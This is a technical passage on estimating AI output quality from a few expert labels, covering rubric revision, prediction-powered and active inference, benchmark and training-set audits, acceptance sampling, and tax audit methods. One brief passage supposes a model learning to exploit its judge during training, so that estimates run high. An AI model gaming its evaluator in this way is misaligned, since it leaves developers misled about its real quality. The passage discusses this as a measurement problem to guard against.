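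Without seeing the rubric, experts can check for such a decline by comparing answers from before and after training. If they preferred the earlier answer in 78% of pairs, as the models did, they would have a 96% chance of choosing it at least 20 times in a sample of 30 pairs. If they had no preference, the chance would be only 5%. Each pair contains two plans that take half an hour each to review, so the check takes 30 hours. Rubrics can therefore replace most item-by-item labels, but the developer still needs some fresh labels to detect when the rubric has stopped working.

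### Revising the rubric

Experts can add a missing criterion once they notice the problem. Asgari and colleagues show that a rubric can be corrected with very little information. They had a model write rubrics for grading computer security reports, then revise them after seeing 36 reports with correct pass-or-fail labels. From the labels, the model learned that reports didn't have to recommend fixes, and it added a check for any other real weakness. The revised rubrics caught every report in the test that omitted a risk the rubric's author hadn't known about.

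Models made the rubrics worse when they revised them without labels. They deleted the new check as "vague", and the share of those omissions caught fell from 100% to between 8% and 25%. A model reviewing a good hand-written rubric added requirements that the task didn't include, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%.

To see which checks matter, Asgari and colleagues divide responsibility for each rejected output equally among the checks that failed it. If three checks fail a correct report, each gets a third of the blame. If only one check fails a flawed report, it gets full credit, because deleting it would let that report pass. Of 186 checks that models deleted, 78 had caught a flaw that no other check caught, and only two had wrongly failed a correct report. Screening proposed revisions with this measure, and protecting checks learned from labels, kept nine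 of ten series of revisions within five points of their starting quality. The security reports had planted flaws, so labeling them was much easier than judging research plans.

These tests revised rubrics for fixed sets of outputs. During reinforcement learning the outputs keep changing, and in Ye and Benton's experiments rubric updates after the first added little. Other methods try to make a rubric harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so the model can't rely on a fixed template. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, have responses compete separately on each aspect of quality, because they found that some aspects got worse while the total score rose. Neither method can add a criterion that experts would consider important but nobody has written down. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*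 (2025) updates the criteria during training by comparing pairs of responses, which can reveal new problems if whoever makes the comparison recognizes them.

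## Estimates from a few expert labels and many model judgments

When a model grades every output, a developer has a huge number of grades but only a few expert labels to check them against. Suppose a model judge has approved 66% of 100,000 research plans. Specialists spent 100 hours labeling 200 of the plans, drawn at random, and approved 60%. The judge's figure has almost no random error but may be badly biased. The specialists' figure is unbiased, with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. *Prediction-powered inference* combines the grades and labels into an unbiased estimate that is usually more precise than one based on the labels alone.

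### Subtracting the judge's average error

The judge has also graded the 200 plans that the specialists labeled, so the developer can compare the verdicts.

| | Specialist approves | Specialist rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge approves | 119 | 19 | 138 |
| Judge rejects | 1 | 61 | 62 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

On these plans the judge approved 69% and the specialists 60%, so the judge's approval rate was 9 points too high. Subtracting 9 points from the judge's 66% gives an estimate of 57%.

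Let f be the judge's verdict on a plan and y the specialist's, each 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. With n labeled plans and N unlabeled ones, the estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i - \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} (f_j - y_j)$$

Because the specialists' plans are a random sample, the judge's average verdict on them has the same expected value as its average verdict on the rest. The two averages of f therefore cancel in expectation, leaving the average of y. This works however poor the judge is, even if it decides every verdict by coin toss.

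A poor judge does add noise. When N is very large, the estimate's variance is close to the variance of y − f divided by n. In the example, that gives a standard error of 2.1 points, compared with 3.5 for the labels alone. With a judge that tossed coins, the standard error would be about 5 points, so the developer would do better to ignore the judge.

Mani, Xu and colleagues point out in *No Free Lunch* (2025) that survey statisticians have long used the same formula under the name "difference estimator".

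### Choosing how much weight the judge gets

*PPI++* (2023) avoids most of the damage from a poor judge by giving its verdicts a weight, λ. If the cheap sample is very large, the developer knows the judge's overall approval rate, μ_f, almost exactly. The estimate is then

$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(\mu_f - \bar{f})$$

where ȳ and f̄ are the approval rates on the labeled plans. The judge approved 69% of the labeled plans but only 66% overall, which suggests that the sample happened to contain too many good plans. The formula therefore lowers the specialists' 60% a little. A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the original method.

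If σ_y² and σ_f² are the variances of the two verdicts and σ_yf is their covariance, the variance of the estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\theta}_\lambda) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_y^2 - 2\lambda\,\sigma_{yf} + \lambda^2 \sigma_f^2\right)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the best weight, σ_yf/σ_f². Substituting it back gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\theta}_{\lambda^*}) = \frac{\sigma_y^2}{n}\left(1 - \frac{\sigma_{yf}^2}{\sigma_y^2\,\sigma_f^2}\right) = \frac{\sigma_y^2}{n}\,(1 - \rho^2)$$

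where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the specialists'. The judge therefore reduces the variance by a factor of 1 − ρ².

The *effective sample size* is the number of expert labels that would give an equally precise estimate without the model judgments. With n expert labels and a correlation of ρ between the judge and the experts, it is n/(1 − ρ²). The correlation in the example is about 0.8, so the 200 labels are equivalent to 200/0.36, or about 556. Specialists would need another 178 hours to reach the same precision without the judge. The formula assumes an unlimited number of model judgments, but the 100,000 in the example give nearly the same result, 554.

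The table shows the effect of other correlations. The second column applies when half the plans are good and the judge errs equally often in each direction.

| Correlation | Agreement with specialists | Share of expert labels saved | What 200 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 65% | 9% | 220 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% | 267 |
| 0.7 | 85% | 49% | 392 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 64% | 556 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 81% | 1,053 |

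Many model judges fall in the upper rows. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people's preferences between chatbot answers 68% of the time. If its errors were balanced, its judgments would have a correlation of about 0.37 with people's, and adding them to 200 human labels would give the same precision as about 231 human labels alone.

A judge can also agree with specialists on most plans and still be useless. Suppose 95% of plans are good, and a judge approves a random 95% without reading them. It agrees with specialists on 90.5% of plans and its approval rate is exactly right, but its verdicts have zero correlation with theirs. The developer needs expert labels to know that the rate is right, and the judge's verdicts don't reduce the number needed.

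### When the judge is no better than the model it grades

Developers most want this kind of help with their newest models, which may be better than any available judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that in this situation the judge can save at most half the expert labels. The theorem has four conditions:

- The expert and the judge both give yes-or-no verdicts.
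- The expert-labeled outputs are a uniform random sample.
- The judge agrees with the expert at least half the time, but no more often than the model's outputs are good.
- The estimate is unbiased and uses only the verdicts, not other information about each output.

Under these conditions ρ² is at most 0.5, so 200 expert labels combined with model judgments give at most the precision of 400 expert labels alone. Adding more model judgments doesn't raise this limit. Neither does a more sophisticated correction, because no unbiased method has a lower variance than the tuned one.

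To see where the limit comes from, suppose 180 of 200 plans are good and the judge agrees with the specialists 90% of the time, so it makes 20 mistakes. If all 20 are approvals of bad plans, the judge has approved everything and provides no information. In the best case, it rejects all 20 bad plans and 20 good ones, so half of its rejections are wrong. The squared correlation is then 0.44, and the 200 labels give as precise an estimate as 360 would without the judge.

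The third condition compares the judge's accuracy with the model's success at the task. This comparison makes most sense when judging and doing the task are about equally hard, as with multiple-choice questions. The limit may not apply when judging is much easier, and it doesn't apply to the opening example, where the judge agreed with specialists on 90% of plans and only about 60% were good. But the same judge saves less expert time as the model improves. If training raised the share of good plans to 95% and the judge still agreed with specialists on 90%, 200 expert labels combined with the judge's would be worth at most about 285 expert labels alone.

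Dorner and colleagues also calculated the best possible gain on real benchmarks. On a general-knowledge test, the gain stayed below a factor of two except when the strongest judges of the time graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. When GPT-4 judged chatbot answers, the gain came close to two in some cases but never reached it. Using a judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts increased the gain somewhat, but it was still below two when the judge graded a stronger model. These models are old, but the proof applies to any judge that meets the conditions, including crowd workers.

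### Spending labels where the judge is unsure

The developer can do better than a uniform sample if it knows which verdicts are doubtful. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, label each output with its own probability p_i and apply inverse-probability weighting to the judge's errors. If A_i is 1 for a labeled output and 0 otherwise, the estimate for all N outputs is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ f_i + \frac{A_i}{p_i}\,(y_i - f_i) \right]$$

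The estimate uses the judge's verdict on every output and adds a correction from the outputs that experts labeled. With yes-or-no verdicts, the estimate's variance is lowest when p_i, the probability that an expert labels output i, is proportional to the square root of the chance that the judge is wrong about that output. This is Neyman allocation applied to the judge's errors instead of to the outputs.

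Suppose 60% of 100,000 plans are good. The judge is wrong on 2% of the 80,000 plans where it is confident and on 32% of the other 20,000. The error rates differ by a factor of 16, so a plan the judge is unsure about should be four times as likely to get a label. The table compares ways to allocate 200 labels.

| Method | Labels on confident verdicts | Labels on doubtful verdicts | Standard error | Effective sample size |
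|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 160 | 40 | 3.5 points | 200 |
| Prediction-powered, uniform sample | 160 | 40 | 2.0 points | 600 |
| Active, best probabilities | 100 | 100 | 1.6 points | 930 |
| Active, overconfident judge | 8 | 192 | 4.2 points | 140 |
| Same, with half the labels drawn uniformly | 84 | 116 | 1.6 points | 910 |

In the fourth row, plans on which the judge states low confidence are 100 times as likely to get a label as those on which it states high confidence. Each error that specialists find among the high-confidence verdicts then counts as more than 10,000 errors, making the estimate less precise than one from the labels alone. Drawing half the labels uniformly almost completely fixes this. Zrnic and Candès use the same half-and-half mixture by default when the judge is retrained as labels arrive. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) proposes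 another way to protect against unreliable confidence.

Zrnic and Candès report that their method can use over 80% fewer labels than a labels-only estimate on data from opinion surveys, a census and protein research. Only part of that saving comes from choosing which items to label, because the figure also includes the gain from using predictions at all. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* recommends starting with a simple human-labeled sample organized by the automatic scores, and adding corrections or adaptive selection only if they improve the result enough to justify their full cost.

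### Comparing two models

Developers often want to know which of two models is better. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) tested prediction-powered comparisons on six sets of machine translations that people had already scored. They treated the average human scores on each full dataset as the truth and repeatedly hid most of the scores.

Intervals based only on a language-model judge's scores were very narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. Using human scores to correct the judge raised that rate to close to 95%, and the intervals were still narrower than those from human scores alone.

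In a comparison of two systems, the share of human labels saved is approximately the squared correlation between the human and automatic score *differences*. A judge that is good at telling easy texts from hard ones may still be little help in deciding which system translated a given text better. Gao and colleagues also found that people should usually score both systems on the same texts. Using different texts increased the variance of prediction-powered estimates by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset.

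A developer may be tempted to measure the judge's errors on one model and reuse the result for the next. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how this can go wrong with the *Rogan–Gladen* correction. Let s be the share of good outputs that the judge approves, t the share of bad outputs that it rejects, and P its overall approval rate. The corrected estimate is

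$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{P + t - 1}{s + t - 1}$$

Suppose 60% of model A's plans are good, and the judge approves 90% of the good ones and rejects 70% of the bad ones. The judge then approves 66% of all A's plans, and the formula correctly gives 60%. Model B also produces 60% good plans, but its bad plans are more persuasive and the judge rejects only 60% of them, so it approves 70% of all B's plans. With the error rates from model A, the formula gives 67% for B, which makes B appear 7 points better than A.

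The denominator, which Fiedler calls J, is 0.6 here. A judge with a J of 0.3 would turn the same 4-point difference in approval into a 13-point difference in estimated quality. In Fiedler's tests on biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other. Using the same error rates for both models led to the confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

In simulations, a tuned prediction-powered estimate with separate labels for each model performed much better. This protection requires expert time. Comparing ten versions of a model, with 200 labels for each, would take 1,000 hours.

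Reusing old labels causes the same problem during training. Suppose a model learns to exploit the judge, and the judge's average overestimate grows from 9 points to 20. An estimate that still subtracts 9 points will be 11 points too high, and its confidence interval will not account for this error. The method is unbiased only if the labeled outputs are a random sample of the ones the developer wants to measure.

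### When there are very few labels

The tuned method can also fail with a valid random sample, because the developer has to estimate the best weight from the same few labels. Mani and colleagues calculated the cost exactly. When both scores follow a normal distribution and the cheap sample is unlimited, tuning beats the labels alone only if

$$|\rho| > \frac{1}{\sqrt{n - 2}}$$

To reduce the variance of the estimate, the model judge's correlation with the expert labels has to exceed 0.24 with 20 labels, but only 0.07 with 200. If the judge is useless, tuning on 20 labels raises the variance by about 5%.

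Overconfidence is a more serious problem. The usual calculation treats the estimated weight as known in advance, so it always gives a smaller variance than the labels alone would, even when the judge's scores are pure noise. In a test on protein data with 20 labels and a correlation of 0.81, the intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time.

Mani and colleagues recommend *cross-fitting*. The developer splits the labels in half, estimates the weight on one half and applies it to the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. This removes the bias, and the resulting intervals were about as reliable as those from labels alone. However, each weight is estimated from only half the labels, so the required correlation rises to 0.35 with 20 labels and 0.10 with 200.

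Gao and colleagues offer a test for comparing two systems that doesn't rely on the normal approximation. It randomly swaps the two systems' scores many times and checks how often chance produces a difference as large as the observed one. In simulations with few labels and occasional extreme scores, the standard test too often found differences that didn't exist. The swap test was reliable, but less likely to detect real differences.

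### Experts who can only rule answers out

Some questions cross so many fields that no available expert can give the full answer. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be sure that the problem isn't the heart. Such a judgment is a *complementary label*, which identifies a wrong answer without giving the right one. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from these labels.

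Each question has K possible answers, and each answer belongs to a different expert's field. For every question, the developer picks one of the K experts at random and asks whether the correct answer lies in that expert's field. A "yes" gives an ordinary label, which identifies the correct answer, and a "no" gives a complementary label, which rules out one answer.

Let A be the model's accuracy and q the share of complementary labels for which the model did *not* choose the answer that the expert ruled out. When the model is right, it always avoids that answer. When it is wrong, the expert has ruled out its answer with probability 1/(K − 1), because each wrong answer is equally likely to come up. So

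$$q = 1 - \frac{1 - A}{K - 1}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \hat{A} = (K - 1)\,\hat{q} - (K - 2)$$

With five fields, a model that avoids the excluded answer 95% of the time has an estimated accuracy of only 4 × 0.95 − 3, or 80%.

Because the formula multiplies q by K − 1, it also multiplies the random error. To match the precision of one ordinary label, the developer needs

$$1 + \frac{K - 2}{A}$$

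complementary labels. At 80% accuracy with five fields, that is 4.75, so matching 200 ordinary labels takes 950 complementary ones. With 16 fields and 20% accuracy, it would take 71 for each ordinary label.

The "yes" answers make the method more efficient because each one is an ordinary label. With five fields, getting 950 "no" answers takes about 1,190 questions, which also produce about 240 "yes" answers. Together, the two kinds of answer give the same precision as about 440 ordinary labels. If experts could answer the questions in full, the narrow questions would be worthwhile only if each took less than about 37% as much time as a full answer.

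Yin and colleagues tested the estimates on exam questions, financial reports and medical abstracts. On the medical abstracts, combining ordinary and complementary labels reduced the typical standard error to 0.73 points, from 0.96 with ordinary labels alone. The complementary labels also helped an automated search find AI agent designs that outperformed hand-designed ones. But the researchers generated all the labels from known answers, so the experiments don't show how reliably real specialists can rule out their own fields. A specialist who wrongly says "no" excludes the correct answer, which lowers the score of a model that chose it.

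The method also needs a question with a fixed set of answers, exactly one of which is right. It could suit a software failure with a single cause, where the engineers for each component can rule out their own part. Research plans don't fit, because the same plan can have a statistical flaw, a programming flaw and an ethical one. If a statistician finds no statistical flaw, specialists in the other fields still have to check the rest of the plan.

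## Measuring errors in a dataset: methods from factories, accounting and tax

A developer that has bought 50,000 labels from a vendor mainly needs to decide whether to accept the batch or send it back, and may not need a precise estimate of the error rate to do so. Factories face the same decision with deliveries of parts, and many use *acceptance sampling*. An inspector checks a random sample and accepts the whole batch if the sample contains no more than a set number of defects. The US military used this method in World War II for bullets, which are destroyed when tested.

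Suppose a specialist checks 100 of the labels, and the developer accepts the batch if at most two are wrong. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, from the US standards agency's engineering handbook, gives the chance of accepting a large batch with error rate p. For n checks and c allowed errors, it is

$$P_a = \sum_{d=0}^{c} \binom{n}{d}\, p^d (1-p)^{n-d}$$

If 1% of the labels are wrong, the specialist has a 36.6% chance of finding no errors, a 37.0% chance of finding one and an 18.5% chance of finding two, so the developer accepts the batch 92% of the time. If 5% are wrong, the developer accepts the batch 12% of the time.

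The last two columns of the table assume that the specialist checks every label in a rejected batch and corrects the errors.

| True error rate | Chance of accepting the batch | Average error rate afterward | Average checks per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 0.9% | 4,100 |
| 2% | 68% | 1.4% | 16,200 |
| 3% | 42% | 1.3% | 29,100 |
| 5% | 12% | 0.6% | 44,100 |
| 10% | 0.2% | 0.02% | 49,900 |

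The final labels are worst when the vendor's error rate is slightly above 2%, because the developer still accepts most of those batches unchanged. Full inspections also account for most of the checking, even with a good vendor. At a 1% error rate, the developer rejects only 8% of batches, but inspecting them in full raises the average from 100 checks per batch to 4,100, or about 2,000 hours at half an hour per check. Returning rejected batches would leave that work to the vendor.

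Plans of this kind, which count defects, are called *attribute sampling plans*. According to *Attribute Sampling Plans*, the usual targets are to reject at most one good batch in 20 and accept at most one bad batch in 10. If "good" means 1% errors and "bad" means 5%, the plan with 100 checks misses both targets. A plan that checks 132 labels and allows up to three errors meets both.

More checks are needed to find at least one error. By the calculation behind the rule of three, 299 checks give a 95% chance of finding one when 1% of labels are wrong. But rejecting a batch over a single error would be harsh, because with 299 checks the developer would also reject 26% of batches in which only one label in 1,000 is wrong.

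These figures assume the specialist is always right. If the specialist wrongly faults 5% of correct labels, a batch with 1% errors will appear to have about 6% errors, and the developer will accept it only 6% of the time. A second specialist can prevent most of these false alarms by rechecking the apparent errors, about six per sample.

### Inspecting everything or nothing

The statistician W. Edwards Deming described a case in which sampling is the wrong compromise. Under his *all-or-none rule*, which SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains, a factory should inspect either every part or none. Let k₁ be the cost of inspecting one part, k₂ the cost of repairing a product that contains a bad part, and p the share of parts that are bad. If the factory inspects n of N parts, the cost is

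$$n k_1 + (N - n)\, p k_2 = N p k_2 + n\,(k_1 - p k_2)$$

This leaves out the cost of replacing bad parts, which is the same whether or not the factory inspects them. Each extra inspection changes the total cost by the same amount, so it is cheapest to inspect everything if p is greater than k₁/k₂, and nothing otherwise.

In one of Deming's examples, a television maker paid $0.30 to test each circuit and $30 to repair a set with a bad one. The break-even error rate was therefore 1%, but only 0.015% of circuits were bad. The company tested every circuit, wasting almost $18 on each television with 60 circuits. In another example, checking a department store transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500. The break-even rate was 0.05% and the actual rate was 0.1%, so the store should have checked every transaction.

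The rule applies to one kind of part at a time. It assumes that the factory tests every finished product, that a product fails the test if the part is bad and passes otherwise, and that replacements are available. The error rate also has to be stable, so even "no inspection" includes enough checks to notice when the rate changes.

If a specialist's check costs $50 and a wrong label does $500 of damage, the break-even error rate is 10%. A developer whose labels are 3% wrong should check none of them. This is the escalation rule for cascades with a perfect checker and the same chance of error for every item. The answer changes if a cheap signal can identify labels that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose it flags 5,000 of 50,000 labels, and 1,000 of those flagged are wrong, but it misses another 500 errors. The flagged labels have a 20% error rate and the others about 1%, so the developer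 should check all the flagged labels and none of the rest. That costs $500,000 in checks and remaining damage, compared with $750,000 for checking nothing and $2.5 million for checking everything.

The damage from a wrong label is much harder to estimate than the cost of repairing a television. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) disputed earlier reports that improved algorithms could learn from wrong answers almost as well as from correct ones. They found that the training data in those reports, which was supposed to be all wrong, still contained correct answers. After correcting this, they found that training on wrong answers gave results 8% to 10% worse in math than training on clean data, and that the improved algorithms did about as well as basic GRPO. In tasks that turn questions into database queries, real annotation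 errors lowered accuracy by 5% to 12%.

These results show that errors can do substantial harm, but they don't give the cost of each wrong label. One random mistake among 50,000 labels may have almost no effect, while 1,000 labels with the same mistake can teach the model to repeat it. Total damage then isn't proportional to the number of errors, and the all-or-none rule may not hold. A developer buying from a new vendor also doesn't know the error rate, so it needs to check a sample before it can apply the rule.

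### Audits of published datasets

A random sample of a dataset gives an estimate of its error rate. Reviewing only the items that software has flagged as suspicious doesn't, because errors may remain among the others. If the software flags a share F of the items, and the error rates are a for flagged items and b for the rest, the overall rate is

$$e = F a + (1 - F)\, b$$

A review of flagged items measures only a. If the reviewers check all of them, F × a is a lower limit on the overall error rate.

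An older audit of image labels shows how far that limit can be below the true rate. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) used software to flag labels in ten popular test sets that conflicted with a classifier's predictions. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged label selected for checking. On average, about half of the flagged labels were wrong, so the error rate was at least 3.3% across the ten datasets and about 6% for the image dataset ImageNet.

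Experts then reviewed random samples of flagged and unflagged ImageNet images, spending about 67 seconds on each. They found problems with 41% of the flagged labels and 16% of the unflagged ones. Since the software had left 89% of images unflagged, Northcutt and colleagues raised their estimate of the dataset's error rate to nearly 20%. By the experts' figures, only about a quarter of the errors were among the flagged images. Many of the errors in unflagged images were mild, however. In more than half of them, the given label was correct but another label also applied.

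#### Hard benchmarks

Recent audits of difficult benchmarks have found much higher error rates. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test covering many academic subjects. Only 668 passed unchanged. Experts repaired another 1,143 and couldn't settle the remaining 689.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, audited six physics benchmarks. Specialists reviewed every question included in the audit from two of them, CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, whether or not a model had answered it correctly. For the other four, they reviewed only the 250 of 502 questions on which the automatic grader had rejected GPT-5.6 Sol's answers. The model was at fault in 12 of these cases. In 143, the question or its reference answer was flawed, and in 95, the grader had rejected a correct answer.

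OpenAI has audited two coding benchmarks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model often failed. For SWE-Bench Pro, engineers reviewed 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged.

| Benchmark | Items reviewed | Reviewers per item | Flawed items among those reviewed | Lower limit for the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
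| Humanity's Last Exam | All 2,500 | Several experts, with help from models | 46%, plus 28% uncertain | 46% |
| CMT-Benchmark | All 50 | One physicist | 60% | 60% |
| CritPt | 56 of 70, limited by available expertise | One physicist | 38% | 30% |
| Four physics benchmarks | 250 of 502, after rejected answers | One or two physics PhD students, plus a third if they disagreed | 57% | 28% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500, often failed by o3 | At least six engineers | 59% | 16% |
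| SWE-Bench Pro | 286 of 731, flagged by a filter | Five engineers | 87% | 34% |

The 57% error rate for the four physics benchmarks can't be applied to all 502 questions, because the audit didn't cover them all. The overall rate could be anywhere from 28%, if every unaudited question was sound, to 79%, if they were all flawed. Reviewing a random sample of 50 unaudited questions would have narrowed that range to about 14 points or less.

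The choice of questions to review also affects the corrected scores. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47% to 79% after Ansari and colleagues removed the flawed ones they had found. But they had looked for flaws only in questions the model seemed to have failed, and removing such questions tends to raise a score even if the flaws didn't cause the failures. The comparison is cleaner for CMT-Benchmark, where the experts reviewed every question and repaired nearly all the flawed ones. The model's score on it rose from 61% to 87%.

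The reviewers were fallible too. Two students judged 196 of the 250 rejected cases and agreed on only 71%. They also saw an AI-written preliminary review, which could have swayed them. The specialists on the other two benchmarks were told to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution.

Another way to flag questions is to look for unusual patterns in many models' answers. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) used this method to pick 50 questions per benchmark for an expert to review. On a well-known set of school math problems, the expert found 16 invalid questions that earlier revisions had missed. The paper reports how many of the 50 were invalid, which measures how well the flagging works but not how many errors the benchmark contains.

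#### Training sets

Errors in training data matter more directly, because the model learns from them. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) audited 17,861 coding tasks from three public datasets by running wrong solutions against their tests. On 30% of the tasks, a plausible but wrong solution earned full reward. The true share is probably higher, because the audit may have missed wrong solutions that would pass on other tasks. Separately, 7% of the tasks had tests that required behavior not mentioned in the instructions.

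In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the opposite error, tests that reject correct solutions. They used two families of language models to find suspected errors and counted only those they could reproduce by running code. Among tasks that a 9-billion-parameter model never solved, 74% had a test that rejected correct solutions, compared with 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved.

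When Zhang and colleagues repaired or removed the faulty tasks, models trained on the corrected set scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two sets of new tasks than models trained on an equal number of original tasks of similar difficulty. Dropping the tasks a model never solves didn't produce the same benefit as the audit. Some unsolved tasks are correctly labeled but hard, and a model can still learn from them.

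Error rates also depend on what counts as an error. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) reports that an audit found errors in 52% of the examples in a popular database-query benchmark. That figure includes errors in the questions and background information. A version of the benchmark that corrects only the reference queries changes 16% of the examples. Before comparing two vendors' error rates, a developer should check that both vendors define errors the same way.

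### When some items count more than others

In accounting, one wrong invoice for $1 million matters more than 100 wrong invoices for $10 each. *Monetary-unit sampling* therefore treats each dollar in the accounts as a separate item. To sample 100 dollars from $10 million of invoices, the auditor picks a random starting point, selects every 100,000th dollar from there, and examines the invoices that contain those dollars. An invoice for $1,000 has a 1% chance of selection, one for $50,000 has a 50% chance, and any invoice for $100,000 or more is certain to be selected.

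If the auditor finds that a $1,000 invoice should have been $600, 40% of its recorded value is wrong. Each selected dollar represents $100,000, so this error adds $40,000 to the estimated total overstatement. If the auditor finds no errors in the sample, they can use the rule of three to conclude with 95% confidence that the total overstatement is below about 3% of the recorded value, or $300,000.

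A developer can do the same with training data by using each item's weight in place of its dollar value. Suppose the developer repeats 1,000 of the 50,000 labels 50 times each during training and uses the others once. The repeated labels then account for just over half of all training examples. If 20% of the repeated labels and 1% of the others are wrong, then 1.4% of all labels are wrong, but those labels make up 10.6% of the training examples.

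A simple random sample of 100 labels would include about two of the repeated ones. If the developer allowed two errors, it would accept this batch 84% of the time. If it instead drew the sample in proportion to training weight, about half of the checks would go to the repeated labels. It would then accept the batch about 0.1% of the time.

This method is poor at finding items with too little weight. An auditor who samples by recorded value will rarely see a large sale that someone recorded as a small one, and will never see a sale that nobody recorded. Similarly, if a filter gives good research plans a weight of zero, a developer who samples by weight will never discover the mistake, and needs a separate random sample of the discarded plans. The number of repetitions is also only a rough measure of influence, because a model may learn little from the fiftieth copy of a label.

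### Catching tax evasion and measuring it

Tax authorities have to find people who owe more tax and also estimate how much tax is missing overall. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, describe how the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) divided these tasks between two programs:

- The National Research Program audited about 15,000 tax returns a year, drawn at random within groups based on income and tax credits. Auditors checked these returns almost line by line. The IRS used the results to estimate the *tax gap*, the difference between what people owe and what they pay, and to train a model that predicts which returns are wrong.
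- Operational audits focused on returns with high risk scores and usually examined specific issues. The IRS used them to collect unpaid tax, but didn't use the results to estimate this part of the tax gap or to train the risk model.

The division protects the estimate from selection bias, but most research audits go to people who owe little or nothing. Henderson and colleagues, some of whom worked at the IRS, tested whether one set of audits could serve both purposes. They treated choosing whom to audit as a bandit problem in which the auditor also has to estimate the average result for everyone.

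Their method, *adaptive bin sampling*, works as follows:

1. A model trained on earlier audits predicts how much extra tax each return would yield.
2. The method converts the predictions into risk scores. One setting controls how strongly these favor the highest predictions.
3. It groups returns with similar scores.
4. For each audit, it draws a group, with a higher chance for groups with higher scores, and then draws a return at random from that group.
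5. Inverse-probability weighting converts the results into an unbiased estimate for all returns.

The researchers simulated this using research audits from 2006 to 2014. Each year, a method could select 600 of more than 10,000 returns and received the results a year later. In the table, bias and spread are percentages of the true average adjustment.

| How the method chose returns | Extra tax found | Bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate | Audits that found under $200 |
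|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53% |
| Highest predictions | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 37% |
| Highest predictions plus a random share, estimate from the model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38% |
| Same, estimate from the random share alone | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38% |
| Adaptive bins, more weight on revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 38% |
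| Adaptive bins, more weight on measurement | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38% |

Adaptive bins found more than three times as much tax as random audits and gave an almost unbiased estimate, but the estimate was much noisier. Its typical error, which combines bias and spread, was at least 25%, compared with about 15% for random audits and 10% for the model's estimate with a random share. Henderson and colleagues still prefer adaptive bins because US agencies have had to produce statistically valid estimates, and nobody can measure a model's bias without a random sample.

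A developer without that legal duty could reasonably choose the model's estimate and use the random share to check it. It could also use prediction-powered inference. Henderson and colleagues suggest that reusing information across years, perhaps with a model's help, could reduce the noise in their method.

They also tried favoring returns with uncertain predictions. This led to more audits of people with high incomes, for whom predictions were least accurate, but didn't find more tax than choosing the returns with the highest predictions. Targeted selection of labels has the same weakness when it uses general uncertainty.

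### Whether audits deter

Tax audits can also change the behavior of people whom nobody audits. In 1972 the economists Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo modeled evasion as a gamble. A taxpayer with income W declares an amount X and pays tax on it at rate t. With probability p, an audit reveals the rest, and the taxpayer pays a penalty at rate f on the undeclared income instead of the ordinary tax. If U measures how much the taxpayer values the money left over, the expected value is

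$$(1-p)\,U(W - tX) + p\,U\big(W - tX - f(W - X)\big)$$

Starting from full honesty, hiding a dollar saves t for certain and costs f with probability p. The taxpayer therefore hides some income if

$$p f < t$$

With a tax rate of 30% and a penalty rate of 60%, audits deter all evasion only if the probability of an audit is at least 50%. If that probability were 1%, the penalty would have to be 30 times the undeclared income. Most countries have low audit rates and much milder penalties, so the model seems to predict far more evasion than occurs.

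In a Danish experiment published in 2011, Henrik Kleven and colleagues worked with the tax authority to audit a random half of about 40,000 taxpayers, and later sent randomly chosen taxpayers letters threatening an audit. People hid almost none of the income that employers and banks had already reported to the authority, where the chance of detection was close to 100%. They hid much more of the income that only they reported. Both the audits and the letters made people declare more of that income.

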